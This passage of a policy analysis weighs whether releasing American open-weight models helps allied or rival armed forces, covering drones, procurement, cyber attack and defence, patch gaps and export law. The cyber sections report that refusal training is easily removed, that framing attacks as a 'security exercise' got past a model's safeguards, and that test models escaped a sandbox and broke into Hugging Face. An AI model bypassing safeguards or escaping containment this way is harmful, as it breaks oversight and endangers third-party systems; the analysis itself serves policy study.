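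The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to some of America's friends (Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand), with an exception for qualifying buyers that have American headquarters. The army of Thailand, a US treaty ally, can download any American open model immediately but might have to wait for a licence to buy the servers to run a large one.

### Small models on drones

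A country's total computing power matters much less for drones, because each drone needs only one small computer. China's National University of Defense Technology kept its distilled drone model small for this reason, and Russia's V2U drone already carries an NVIDIA module despite American export controls. A module with 16 gigabytes of memory could run gpt-oss-20b, but that model is text-only and could not pick out targets.

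An army that wants to use AI on drones needs suitable training images, factories that can mass-produce drones, and soldiers who report what failed. Carlos Perez of the security company TrustedSec told The Cipher Brief that Ukraine has shown how AI can support autonomous drone operations and adapt to changes on the battlefield, while the United States is still learning. Russia has gained similar experience in the same war. China has more manufacturing capacity than Russia or Ukraine, and Probasco and colleagues found that the PLA has asked for a system that can control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles.

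Among US allies and partners, Ukraine may have the force best able to use a small model in combat, even though much richer countries have far more computing power. Ding and Dafoe's theory does not fit this case well unless it includes the foreign industry that supports Ukraine.

### Data, testing and officers

Chinese experts have described several problems that better model weights would not solve. CSET's *China's Military AI Roadblocks* draws on 59 journal articles that PLA officers, defence engineers and academics published between 2020 and 2022. They worried about how the PLA collects, manages and analyses military data, how well it tests new systems, and whether it could develop high-end sensors. They also worried about cyber security, communications in a major war and whether AI can be trusted, but CSET notes that the US military seems to have similar problems.

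These articles appeared before or around ChatGPT's release, so they may not describe the PLA in 2026. Researchers who want funding also have a reason to emphasise problems they could help solve. But data and testing problems are slow to fix, and a force that doesn't test a model properly may not notice when the model starts making mistakes.

Probasco and colleagues found that the PLA sees AI decision aids as a way to make up for perceived weaknesses in its officer corps. The Takshashila Institution's *What's so Intelligent About China's Warfare?* (2026) adds that PLA writers often treat AI as a shortcut around a lack of combat experience, and warns that this may hide deeper problems in training and in cooperation between the services.

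A good model might help a weak officer more than a strong one, because the weak officer makes more mistakes that it could prevent. But a weak officer is also less likely to notice when the model is wrong. The PLA seems aware of this danger. Its newspaper, PLA Daily, has warned that models could damage military decisions by giving commanders the answers they want, according to the South China Morning Post. Lim (2026), in *China’s Military Says AI Can’t Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, reports that the newspaper has also said for years that machines may sort data and draft options but cannot replace commanders.

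American and Israeli forces have recently used AI in their war against Iran. PLA Daily called it the first campaign in which AI was part of every stage of operations, from analysing intelligence to assessing results, according to Liu in *Iran war shows ‘strategic value’ of AI for China’s military*. Israel is the only American partner in the campaign, and its example does not show that Japan or Poland could do the same. China can also learn from watching, but it will not get the data and habits that come from fighting.

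### Procurement speed

China seems to be faster than the United States at starting military AI projects. The PLA often requests results within three to six months and sets small budgets, which Probasco and colleagues interpret as a sign of experimentation. It also looks beyond its traditional arms companies, which have struggled to develop this technology. McFaul and Bresnick report that it has requested products from commercial companies such as the drone maker DJI and the speech-recognition company iFlytek. In August 2025 one unit wanted a DeepSeek system that could translate, answer questions, write documents, analyse flight paths and compare images.

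By contrast, American defence procurement has "moved at a glacial pace", according to CSET researchers quoted in Hvylya's *China's Defense AI Experiments Move Faster Than the Pentagon Can Procure*. Congress passed reforms for 2026 that should reduce delays and make commercial products easier to buy. Aaron Estes, a former US defence and intelligence official, told The Cipher Brief that the Pentagon's biggest obstacle was turning prototypes into systems that people trust enough to use.

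Quick purchases do not show that the PLA has closed this gap. Probasco and colleagues found no major weapons systems among the requests they studied. Purges in China's defence industry and military research organisations, covered in Asia Society's *PLA Watch #18* (2026), may also slow some projects.

The Pentagon's record is also weak evidence of how fast its allies adopt AI. Smaller organisations may find it easier to change, and some small countries have been quick to adopt AI in civilian life. The Cipher Brief, citing Stanford's AI Index, puts adoption at 61% in Singapore and 54% in the United Arab Emirates, compared with 28% in the United States. Civilian use gives an army more recruits and suppliers who know the technology, though it doesn't guarantee military use. A study of allied tenders, similar to CSET's study of Chinese ones, would be a better guide.

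### What allies can borrow

Few allies can match China's AI industry on their own. South Korea is one of the stronger ones, and SK Telecom's group trained its model on up to 1,536 NVIDIA chips. DeepSeek alone has computing power equivalent to about 20,000 NVIDIA H-series chips, according to the minutes Zhang saw. The first figure covers one training run and the second covers a whole company, but the gap is still wide, and DeepSeek is only one of several large Chinese developers.

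Allies that run the same model can make up for some of this by sharing tests, software and fine-tuned versions, so a small army doesn't need to do all of the work itself. The United States could also provide engineers or computing power. This fits Horowitz's point that states may use alliances to get what they cannot afford. Russia, Iran and North Korea help one another too, but they lack NATO's long practice of planning and operating together.

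Two forces that share a model still need compatible data formats and secure connections to work together, and their governments have to agree on who may see what. Washington might refuse to share a version fine-tuned on American secrets, even with a close ally. Much of the advantage allies could have over China therefore depends on cooperation that a public release does not provide.

Better models may also reduce the need for engineers. Moonshot says Kimi K3 can carry out long software projects with minimal human oversight. A ministry with a small technical staff could use such a model to connect old databases or write supporting software for a new system, though someone would still have to check the results. This would help Denmark or Estonia, but also Iran and North Korea.

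### Which forces come out ahead

The evidence does not show that American allies in general can use the same weights better than rivals can. China has more engineers, AI companies and total computing power than nearly every individual ally, and it probably makes small purchases faster than the United States. But rich allies can buy better chips than China can, and Ukraine and Israel have combat experience that the PLA lacks. Allies compare much more favourably with Iran and North Korea, because most allies have more money, better access to chips and larger civilian industries. Russia is harder to compare with allies because it has little computing power but extensive experience with drones.

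Nobody seems to have published a test of two forces using the same model for the same military task, so this judgement relies on indirect evidence. The timing is also uncertain. The Cipher Brief argues that a model lead of a few months matters little to armed forces because they take years to absorb AI, and Ding and Dafoe would expect the largest effects to take even longer.

The armed forces that will probably gain most from an American open model are those that have money and engineers but no model near the frontier that they trust and control. Britain, Japan and South Korea fit that description better than any rival except perhaps Russia, which can already use the Chinese model Kimi. North Korea, Iran and the smallest allies have less capacity to use a model, so even a much better one might not change much for them. The forces with the most capacity often have the least need for a new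 model. China, for example, already has better models than the American open ones. If an American open model overtook the Chinese ones, China would have more capacity to use it than any single ally.

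## In cyber operations, does open release favour attackers or defenders?

A general-purpose language model comes closest to being a weapon in cyber operations. A model that can find a flaw in enemy software and write a program to take advantage of it (an exploit) does much of an attacker's work itself, whereas a model that drafts reports helps an army only through the people who read them. A defender can use the same ability to find the flaw first and issue an update that removes it (a patch). Which side gains more from an open release depends largely on how quickly each can act on what the model finds.

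### The defenders' argument and Amodei's reply

In their July 2026 letter, Microsoft and other companies assume that attackers use advanced AI, that defenders need comparable models and that many teams will find and repair more flaws. For armed forces, the argument also depends on defenders needing to run these models on private systems, because a navy can't send a missile's code to an outside server.

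*More than 30 companies form open-source AI alliance* (Kelley, 2026) reported on 27 July that companies had formed the Open Secure AI Alliance to strengthen industry support for continued access to open models. The alliance shows that continued access has wide commercial backing, but this is not evidence about who would win a cyber conflict.

Replying for Anthropic, Dario Amodei argued that broad access may help attackers more, but he relied on an example from biology, so he did not show that attackers have the advantage in software. He wanted tests before release to settle such questions, and accepted that they would work only if China took part. The balance between attackers and defenders also depends on how fast a port or an air force installs patches, which tests of a model's abilities can't measure.

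### What attackers can already download

In October 2026 the strongest open model for cyber operations was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Zhipu. It performed about as well as the best closed models of six to seven months earlier (Barry, Epoch AI, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). GLM-5.3 scored 160, between OpenAI's GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162), while the best closed models scored 171 (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Some of these scores come from only a few tests.

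That lag is about twice the three months Raschka measured in December for open models in general. Timing explains part of the difference, because Epoch AI took its measurement about seven weeks after Zhipu published the weights of GLM-5.3 and before Moonshot published those of Kimi K3.1 Pro.

In July, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) found a slightly shorter lag in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*: four to seven months, down from six to ten for models released between January and September 2025. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. In a simulated attack on a company network, it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, almost seven months older. UK AISI gives the simulation less weight because it has fewer tests of that kind. Its American counterpart, CAISI, also rated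 GLM-5.2's cyber ability similar to Opus 4.6's.

In a joint test by UK AISI and CAISI, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in the same simulated network, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models. Kimi K3 finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The network had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so a well-guarded military network would be harder to attack. The Decoder reported that Kimi K3 scored 32% on a separate test of writing exploits, while the leading American models averaged 76.2%. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* attributes the remaining gap less to missing knowledge than to trouble continuing a long operation after setbacks.

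GLM-5.3 came out a few weeks later. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported Zhipu's own figures, which showed the model beating Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at finding known flaws but trailing both at exploiting them. If these figures are right, they are good news for defenders, who can repair a flaw without building an exploit.

The premise that attackers will have strong models anyway is therefore true up to the level of GLM-5.3. An American open model that is no better at hacking than GLM-5.3 gives rivals no new ability to attack. But one that is only a month behind the cyber frontier would move rivals that depend on open models forward by five or six months, compared with two months in the earlier worked example, which used general scores.

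Some state attackers may not depend on open models. *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), by the American defence consultancy Booz Allen, says that by mid-August suspected Chinese actors had reportedly used autonomous AI against several government organisations in an Asian country. Zhipu had not yet published GLM-5.3's weights, so that release can't explain the attacks.

### Do defenders need the weights?

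The best evidence that AI helps defenders comes from a closed model. In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview through a programme called Project Glasswing. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that these organisations found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, said it fixed 423 security bugs in April, compared with roughly 420 in the previous 14 months (CryptoSlate, *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*).

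Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) credits its results to better techniques for directing the models as well as to the models themselves, so a ministry that only downloads weights should not expect to match them.

In *The zero-days are numbered*, Mozilla's developers argue that defenders can finally win. Until now, they write, defenders could only hope to make attacks too expensive for anyone without a practically unlimited budget. China's and Russia's cyber forces come closest to having such budgets. Cheap and capable open models may therefore add more to the capabilities of criminals and poorer states than to those of the strongest rivals.

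Project Glasswing shows that defenders need capable models, but not that developers have to publish the weights. The argument for publishing them is that some defenders can't get access otherwise. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both require organisations to register before using their models that are best at exploiting security flaws. Allies with access can still lose it, as they did with Mythos 5 in June 2026.

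Allies could run GLM-5.3 themselves instead, but a Chinese model is a poor choice for finding software flaws. If its developer had trained it to overlook certain flaws, its report on code containing them would look the same as a report on clean code. These allies would have less reason to distrust an American open model of about the same ability.

Cost also matters, because armed forces own a lot of old code. UK AISI estimated that one long run on its simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open model that performed somewhat worse. At the lowest price, a defender could check software that nobody has reviewed for decades. An attacker pays the same price but can stop after finding one useful flaw, while the defender has to keep looking for the rest.

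### Finding flaws faster than anyone can patch them

Having more people look for flaws makes software safer only if they report what they find, the maker writes a patch and users install it. AI speeds up finding flaws far more than installing patches. A published patch also shows attackers where the flaw was, which leaves users exposed until they install it, a period security researchers call the patch gap.

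*Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) reports tests at Anthropic of how well models with their safeguards switched off could turn published patches into exploits. Mythos Preview produced working exploits from eight of 18 Firefox patches in about 12 hours. The median fix reached users in a new release 19 days after becoming public. The tests covered one component of the browser on its own, which is easier to attack than the whole browser.

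Epoch AI's *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman, Barry and colleagues, 2026) showed in October that an open model, GLM-5.3, could attack the Firefox browser using only the information that was public when each version came out. The model succeeded against all six versions released between 17 September and 26 October, each for about $1,000 and in less than 48 hours. Mozilla was already releasing updates about once a week. The researchers had first spent more than $100,000 on preparation and experiments, and a similar sum was not enough to break into Google's Chrome. They also reported a previously unknown flaw to Mozilla, which fixed it. They made no claim about the overall balance between attack and defence.

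A simple formula shows what faster exploits do to different users. Let I be the number of days between the publication of a fix and its installation, and E the number of days an attacker needs to build an exploit from it. Then:

days exposed = max(0, I − E)

A Firefox user who gets a fix after 19 days is safe from an attacker who needs a month to build an exploit, but is exposed for 17 days to one who needs only two days. A warship that gets new software every 180 days, a figure chosen only for illustration, is exposed for 150 days to the slower attacker and 178 days to the faster one. Faster exploits therefore add little to the danger for the ship, which grows mainly because AI finds more flaws and lets more attackers use them.

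None of these studies measured how fast armed forces install patches. Xiao and colleagues note that patches for industrial control systems and medical devices often have to wait for scheduled maintenance or for the manufacturer. Old weapons are probably at least as slow to patch, because a force has to test a changed system before relying on it, and may need the original contractor to change the code.

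But weapons have some protection that a browser lacks, because a rival may be unable to get a copy of the weapons' software or reach them over a network. The ports, railways and power companies that allied forces depend on seem more exposed, because many of them use commercial equipment that anyone can buy and study.

If a force patches slowly, releasing a model that is more capable at cyber tasks than any existing open model would probably help attackers more than defenders at first. Attackers can use an exploit as soon as it works, while the force waits for its next maintenance period to patch. Rivals have old equipment too, and allied cyber forces can use the same model to search it for flaws.

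### What Moonshot removed from Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot tried to make an open model less useful to attackers before publishing it. The company had noticed that Kimi got steadily better at exploiting flaws in the later stages of training. It traced this to security material in the general training data and security tasks in the model's practice exercises. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), Moonshot left both out when training the version it released, but kept the ordinary coding tasks.

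Moonshot then compared the two versions on its own test of exploiting recently disclosed flaws. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that the version trained with the security material solved 90.5% of the tasks and the released version 81%. The filtering doubled the failure rate, but it undid only a sixth of the improvement since the original Kimi K3, which had solved 33.3%. Most of the ability apparently came with general programming skill.

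An attacker who wanted a better model could also use DeepSeek's open V4.1-Flash, which scored 85.7% by Moonshot's count. Moonshot says that it aimed to keep open weights from extending the frontier of cyber ability, and that K3.1 Pro remains behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. Outsiders can't check that comparison because it relies on a private test. Moonshot also argues that open access helps teams that maintain old, rarely reviewed code. But the filtering may have made the model less useful to those teams as well as to attackers, since finding a flaw is a large part of exploiting it.

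### Why safeguards in published weights can be removed

Developers usually train a model to refuse harmful requests instead of filtering its training data. This changes how the model responds but leaves most of its knowledge in place. Anyone with the weights can train it further and weaken the refusals, as EdgeRunner AI did for legitimate purposes when it made its military model. UK AISI describes refusal training as often easy to reverse. The filters and monitoring that protect a hosted model run on the provider's servers, so they do not come with the download.

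Attackers may not need to change the weights. In simulated tests by Fasano and colleagues, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, but failed against Claude with its safeguards on. Anthropic, which develops Claude, competes with Zhipu, which develops GLM-5.3, but Epoch AI's experience was similar. Its researchers described their attacks on Firefox to GLM-5.3 as a security exercise, and the model never refused.

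Filtering should be harder to reverse, because the model never learned the missing material and someone has to supply it. That may stop a criminal with little expertise, but it is a weaker obstacle to a state whose cyber force can train the model on its own collection of working attacks. Moonshot's comparison does not show how much training would restore the lost 9.5 percentage points.

### Does a delay give allies time to patch?

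UK AISI regards the gap between closed and open models as time for defenders to prepare. In the clearest case, almost five months passed between the announcement of Mythos Preview in April and the publication of GLM-5.3's weights in late August. Zhipu added two weeks to the wait by holding back the weights while it tested its controls and let selected security partners use the model. That delay was shorter than the 19 days Firefox fixes typically took to reach users in the spring.

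Even a five-month delay between a closed model and an equally capable open one is too short to patch some equipment. Suppose defenders need 60 days to find a flaw with the closed model and 30 to write and test a patch. They then have about 60 days to install it before the open model appears. That is plenty of time to update an office computer, but not a ship that gets new software every 180 days. The delay also helps allies much less if they can't use the closed model during those five months.

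Defenders used the time to find 10,000 vulnerabilities through Project Glasswing, but that count doesn't measure how many patches reached the machines that needed them.

Events since August are hard to interpret. Nathan Lambert, a prominent supporter of open models, argued in early autumn that little had changed in the month after GLM-5.3's release, and that even releasing Mythos openly in April would have been more or less fine. Then came a wave of disclosures of serious vulnerabilities, which people in the industry called "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stood by his view but admitted to being nervous about it. He stressed, correctly, that finding an exploit is only one step in a successful attack. But the lack of a visible disaster is weaker evidence about armies than about criminals, because a government that found a way into an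 allied power grid might keep it for a war.

A defence ministry could use its own systems to measure the value of the delay between a closed model and an open one of similar ability. For each flaw that closed models found in its software, it would record when each machine received the patch. When the open model came out, testers would run it against copies of those systems and count the flaws it could still exploit. The delay would have been long enough if few remained. Otherwise, the ministry would need to separate known flaws still awaiting a patch from new ones that the closed models had missed, because installing patches faster would fix only the known ones.

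## Can allies receive the weights without rivals receiving them too?

A developer that publishes a model can decide what goes into it and when it comes out, but not who downloads it. Delaying a release, testing the model first or leaving out dangerous knowledge therefore holds back allies along with rivals. To give allies more than rivals get, a developer has to share the weights privately or install a closed model on the ally's premises, and somebody has to decide which countries to trust. A licence banning rival armies from using a published model would work only if those armies obeyed it.

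### Licences that exclude rival forces

A licence that bars rivals from using the weights lets allies keep all the benefits of holding them, but it removes only the rivals' legal right to use them. Meta's licence for Llama prohibited military use, but Chinese army researchers still built ChatBIT on Llama. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), a report from a Brussels think tank, cites the case as an example of how hard such terms are to enforce.

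This is only one case, but any developer would struggle to detect a foreign army's breach of its terms or to win damages for it. A unit that got the weights from someone else may never have agreed to those terms. Mishcon de Reya's *Examining Anthropic’s proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026), a commentary from a London law firm, raises the same problem with terms of service that forbid distillation.

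A licence may still discourage companies that supply rival forces but also do business in the United States or Europe. Llama's terms delayed friendly forces, but a developer could avoid this by allowing military use in general and naming only the armies it wants to exclude.

### Publishing later, or only after tests

An American company could hold its open models near the Chinese level, as Withers suggested, by keeping each new model closed until a Chinese open model matches it and then publishing the weights. Judging by Moonshot's 2026 releases, the wait might last only two or three months, or longer where cyber ability is the concern. But the company would be giving away a product it was still selling, so the government might have to pay it to publish. Until the weights were published, allies would depend on hosted access, which Washington can withdraw.

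Release could also depend on what a model can do. Özcan and colleagues propose tiers of openness, in which developers publish weights only when they have credible evidence that they can reduce the risks enough. They found no common standard for such decisions, so one company can publish a model that another would consider too dangerous. The compulsory tests that Dario Amodei wants would help create one. In his statement for Anthropic, he welcomed industry proposals to test the most capable models and exempt less capable ones, such as those from start-ups and universities. Mishcon de Reya also prefers rules based on capability to rules based on openness, but thinks AI companies shouldn't set the thresholds alone.

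These tests would check whether a model helps with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and whether it behaves as its developers intend. A model could pass them all and still help an army plan its supplies or sort intelligence reports. To measure a rival's gain, testers would need a different test that compares the American model with the best Chinese open one on the same military tasks. They would have to fine-tune both models first, since a rival will fine-tune whatever it downloads. If the American model did clearly better, publishing it would help rivals, even if it were safe for the public.

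### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

Moonshot left security material out of Kimi K3.1 Pro's training, but the model kept most of its hacking ability. Amodei calls another method, modular training, promising but doesn't describe it in detail. Anthropic and the company AE Studio have researched it. The general idea is to make a model store what it learns about a dangerous subject in a separate group of weights, which the developer can remove before publishing the rest.

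The developer could then publish the ordinary model and give the removed module privately to allied cyber units, so that only allies would have the dangerous part. But a single leaked module might work with every published copy.

The method also works better for fairly narrow subjects, such as how to make a particular virus. Much of what makes a model useful to an army is general ability, such as translating, planning and writing code, and a developer can't remove that without ruining the model for everyone. Hacking ability is difficult to remove because it relies so heavily on programming skill. As with Moonshot's filtering, a state with suitable data could also train the missing knowledge back in.

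### Confidential transfer to allied governments

Dees, the retired general, uses the term "open-source" for the models he wants Washington and its closest allies to control. But the weights can't be public if only these governments are to control the models.

His proposal makes more sense as a confidential transfer, in which a company or the US government gives the weights to allied defence ministries under a security agreement. He suggests one arrangement that would fit this, an allied framework that keeps systems compatible while preserving national control.

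A developer could give an allied ministry a confidential copy of even its best model, and the ministry would get the main benefits of having the weights. Publishing that model would give it to rivals too. But secret weights would be less convenient than public ones to share with contractors or run on drones and laptops that an enemy might capture.

The main danger is theft, which becomes more likely with each new holder. Let p be the chance that a holder loses the weights to a spy or hacker in a given year, and n the number of holders. If the chance is the same for each and their losses are independent, then:

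chance of at least one theft = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose each holder of the weights has an independent 2% chance of having them stolen within a year, a figure chosen only for illustration. The chance of at least one theft that year rises to 18% with ten holders and 48% with 32, the number of NATO members.

Some ministries protect secrets much better than others. If nine holders each have a 1% chance of losing the weights and a tenth has a 20% chance, the chance that at least one loses them is 27%. Without the tenth, it is 9%. Leaving out one careless ally can reduce the risk more than leaving out several careful ones. Contractors with their own copies count as holders too, so a ministry that invites more companies to bid for work increases the risk.

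The weights would need to stay secret for less time than the design of a fighter aircraft, because a stolen model loses most of its value to a rival once the rival can download an equally good one. Raschka's December measurement put that delay at about three months. With 32 holders, the risk over three months is 15%, compared with 48% over a year. But a spy with lasting access to one ministry's network could take each new model as it arrived, leaving China with no lag.

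Weights can be stolen even when only the developer holds them. Mishcon de Reya argues that keeping weights closed does little against anyone who can train a comparable model or steal one. That is a good reason not to count on secrecy for long, but a confidential transfer can still be worthwhile. If China stole the weights, it might keep them to itself, whereas a public release would also arm Russia, Iran and North Korea.

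### A closed model in the ally's own data centre

A developer can also install a closed model in an ally's data centre without letting the ally copy the weights. One way to do this is confidential computing, in which the processor works on data inside a protected area that the machine's operator can't read. According to CNAS's *American AI Exports Need a Sovereignty Solution* (2026), confidential computing lets a government train, fine-tune and query models on sensitive data that even the cloud company can't see. By April 2026, at least two American cloud companies offered it in countries including Brazil, India and South Africa. It costs more than ordinary cloud computing, so some governments may not be able to afford it.

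In principle, the same technique can hide a developer's weights from the ally that owns the building. The ally could still use the model with secret data and, if the developer allowed it, fine-tune it. The ally couldn't inspect the weights, pass them to a new contractor or copy them to another site. To steal the weights, rivals would have to break into the network and defeat the hardware protection.

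Protecting the weights from theft conflicts with guaranteeing that the ally can keep using them. Encrypting them with a key that the developer must renew every month limits what a thief could do, but it also lets the developer, or the US government through the developer, stop the model. If the ally holds a permanent key, nobody can switch the model off from outside, but a spy in the ally's ministry has a better chance of stealing a usable copy. The Pentagon's installation of Claude seems closer to the second arrangement, since Anthropic told a court that it had no kill switch. It is uncertain whether an American company would offer Poland or South Korea the same terms.

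A promise from the company wouldn't be enough, because a Commerce Department order would override it, as Anthropic's customers found in June 2026. A useful guarantee would have to come from the US government, perhaps as an export authorisation that couldn't be revoked for a fixed number of years. It should also cover updates, or the ally would be left with an ageing model. No ally seems to have announced such a guarantee.

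The ally would also have to negotiate what the model refuses to do. In July 2026, OpenAI models taking part in an internal hacking test escaped their sandbox and broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI had reduced their refusals for the test. Mishcon de Reya points out that Hugging Face's defenders were using commercial models that restricted the cyber abilities they needed. An allied cyber unit with the standard version of a closed model could face the same restrictions.

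Local data centres are also vulnerable to attack. CNAS reports that Iranian strikes on the United Arab Emirates disabled two of Amazon's three data centres there, and that Emirati rules on keeping data in the country limited the use of backups abroad. CNAS concludes that governments should keep only their most sensitive work at home. The strikes also give armed forces a reason to hold the weights themselves, because they can then store copies in several bunkers, or in another ally's territory, before a war starts. With a closed model, they would need the developer's agreement for each site.

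### What export law covers

American export law restricts a company that gives weights to one ally more than a company that gives them to everyone. The law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) that the Commerce Department has long treated offering software for download abroad as an export, but has historically not treated letting foreigners use software on an American server as one. The rules exempt published software and technology, meaning anything made available to the public without restrictions on passing it on. A private transfer to the Polish defence ministry is therefore an export, for which Commerce can require a licence, while weights that anyone can download from Hugging Face fall outside the rules.

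The Biden administration kept that exemption in its AI diffusion rule of January 2025, the first American rule to control model weights specifically. The rule would have required a licence to export the weights of advanced closed models anywhere in the world, with exceptions. For chips and weights, it divided countries into three groups: close allies that faced almost no restrictions, countries under an American arms embargo, and everyone else (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). The Commerce Department exempted published weights because it judged that their economic and social benefits outweighed the risks at the time.

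CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* noted that this gave countries in the middle group a reason to prefer open models. If these countries trained a powerful model of their own on chips covered by US rules, those rules would also apply to the weights unless the countries published them.

The diffusion rule never had any practical effect, because the Trump administration announced in May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, that it would not enforce it. The text stayed in the regulations until November 2026, when a new rule on data centres removed most of it, including the entry for model weights on the list of controlled items, according to Morrison Foerster. The new rule's official text, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), tightened controls on chips but did not create a new category for weights.

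Cheung and Wang's claim in August that Washington had no legal tool for controlling model weights is broadly right for published weights but too sweeping for unpublished ones. The Commerce Department can send a company a confidential letter requiring a licence for a particular product, as it did with Anthropic in June. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that the letter was lawful. The letter cited a regulation on military intelligence users in a few countries, including Russia and China, yet it covered foreigners of almost every nationality. It also treated using a hosted model as an export, although users never receive the weights.

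The second objection would not apply to a transfer of the weights themselves, which the article says is probably a release of technology. So Commerce has a stronger legal basis for stopping a confidential transfer to an ally than it had for switching off Fable 5. Its power to stop an American developer from publishing weights is much less clear. The exemption for published material reflects the First Amendment's free-speech protections, so a ban would probably be challenged in court.

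Commerce can also permit transfers to particular recipients. In late June it partly lifted the restrictions on Mythos 5 for a list of named organisations, including their foreign employees, according to Tech Policy Press. A similar letter could approve a transfer of weights to named allied defence ministries. A ministry that already held the weights could keep running them if Commerce later withdrew its approval, but it might not get the next version.

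### Approval without a licensing law

Since June 2026 the US government has also influenced when companies release their best models. An executive order of 2 June asked for a voluntary framework and said it did not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for releasing models. Ten days later the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's models. OpenAI then limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and reportedly got approval for a broad release on 8 July. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that these steps amount to licensing in practice.

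The administration finalised its framework in early August without publishing it. The Center for American Progress, a think tank that often opposes the administration, says the framework covers models that match or exceed the most advanced available. That description fits the events, but the models involved were all closed, so they don't show how officials would treat an open release. If the description is accurate, an open model six months behind the frontier, like Amazon's Ergo, would not be covered, but one close to the frontier might be. A developer planning to publish a model that advanced would be wise to ask officials first.

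By August members of Congress had introduced two bills on the subject, the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act. The Center for American Progress calls both early attempts at a legal framework. It wants Congress to let the president temporarily restrict a dangerous model, with public disclosure and court review, and to apply these safeguards to open-weight models too. Clear rules would be an improvement for allies even if they allowed some restrictions, because defence ministries could plan for them.

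### The American AI Exports Program

The government's main programme for exporting American AI includes open models. The Commerce Department invited applications in April 2026 through the International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026). Groups of companies had to offer a full package of hardware, data systems, models, security and applications, and defence was one of the listed uses. Americans must normally own and control at least 51% of any company whose model is in the package.

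Open-weight models can qualify without American ownership if an American company installs, adapts, secures and supports them, so a package could contain a Mistral model run by an American contractor. Packages may not include open-weight models from developers based in or controlled by China or another "country of concern", as defined in the US defence authorisation act for 2026. The ownership rules leave unclear whether a model qualifies if an American company adapts it from the Chinese model Qwen and publishes it under its own name. This matters because many of the largest American open models began as Chinese ones.

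Companies submitted 78 applications by the summer deadline, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026). *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (Stan, 2026) reports that Commerce selected the first 33 groups on 16 November. By then the program was called the American SI Exports Program, because the administration had replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in official documents. American diplomats will offer foreign buyers a menu of the packages. Sellers may get faster export reviews and help finding government finance. From 30 November, companies could also apply for support on a single deal without offering the full package.

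The programme can give allies the engineers, secure servers and support that don't come with downloaded weights. But it doesn't protect buyers from being cut off. Its benefits go mainly to the sellers, and even a company selected for it isn't guaranteed an export licence. CNAS suggested using the programme's financing to help pay for confidential computing in sensitive fields, including defence, and offering open models only after rigorous tests for dangerous abilities.

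*It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* (Winter-Levy and Tawil, 2026) warned in June that the programme might only approve deals that companies would have made anyway. A rich ally that can already buy closed American models would then gain little from it. The programme could make more difference to a country choosing between American and Chinese suppliers, and Commerce says proposals for such markets will generally have a stronger case.

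### What third countries would accept

To share weights privately, Washington would have to sort countries by how much it trusts them. The diffusion rule did this, and the administration abandoned it after protests from American partners, allies and industry, according to Morrison Foerster. A list of governments trusted with secret weights would probably be much shorter than the rule's list of close allies. Washington might leave out India, Brazil or the Emirates, and it would have reason to be cautious, since each extra holder increases the risk of theft.

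Governments mean different things when they say they want independence. CNAS reports that in February 2026, delegates from more than 100 countries adopted a declaration defining AI sovereignty as "complete independence" from foreign technology platforms. Britain's AI minister described it more modestly, as having enough strategic leverage to secure access. Honduras invoked national ownership when it launched a sovereign AI platform, but an American company, MeetKai, built it with the state telephone company. A closed American system run with a local partner may satisfy a government like Honduras's, but it wouldn't satisfy one that fears an American order to switch it off.

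Suppliers quickly appealed to that fear in June 2026. The day after the order against Anthropic, Zhipu released GLM-5.2 and advertised it as a model that any company could download and use regardless of borders. A day later, the city government of Rio de Janeiro published a model built on Qwen. The Japanese company Sakana advertised its Fugu Ultra as frontier capability without the risk of export controls. Lawfare treats all three as responses to the American order. Zhipu can't have trained GLM-5.2 overnight, so the order probably affected the model's timing and advertising more than its existence. But the advertising shows that suppliers, including one from a close American ally, thought customers wanted models that export controls couldn't cut off.

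CNAS recommends offering closed frontier models to trusted countries and tested open models to those that insist on control. That division seems the most workable, and it gives third countries models they can keep whatever Washington does later. But Russia could download the same open models as India, so the United States couldn't make them much better than the best Chinese ones without helping rivals. It would have to win over third countries in other ways, such as offering better support or covering the languages they use.
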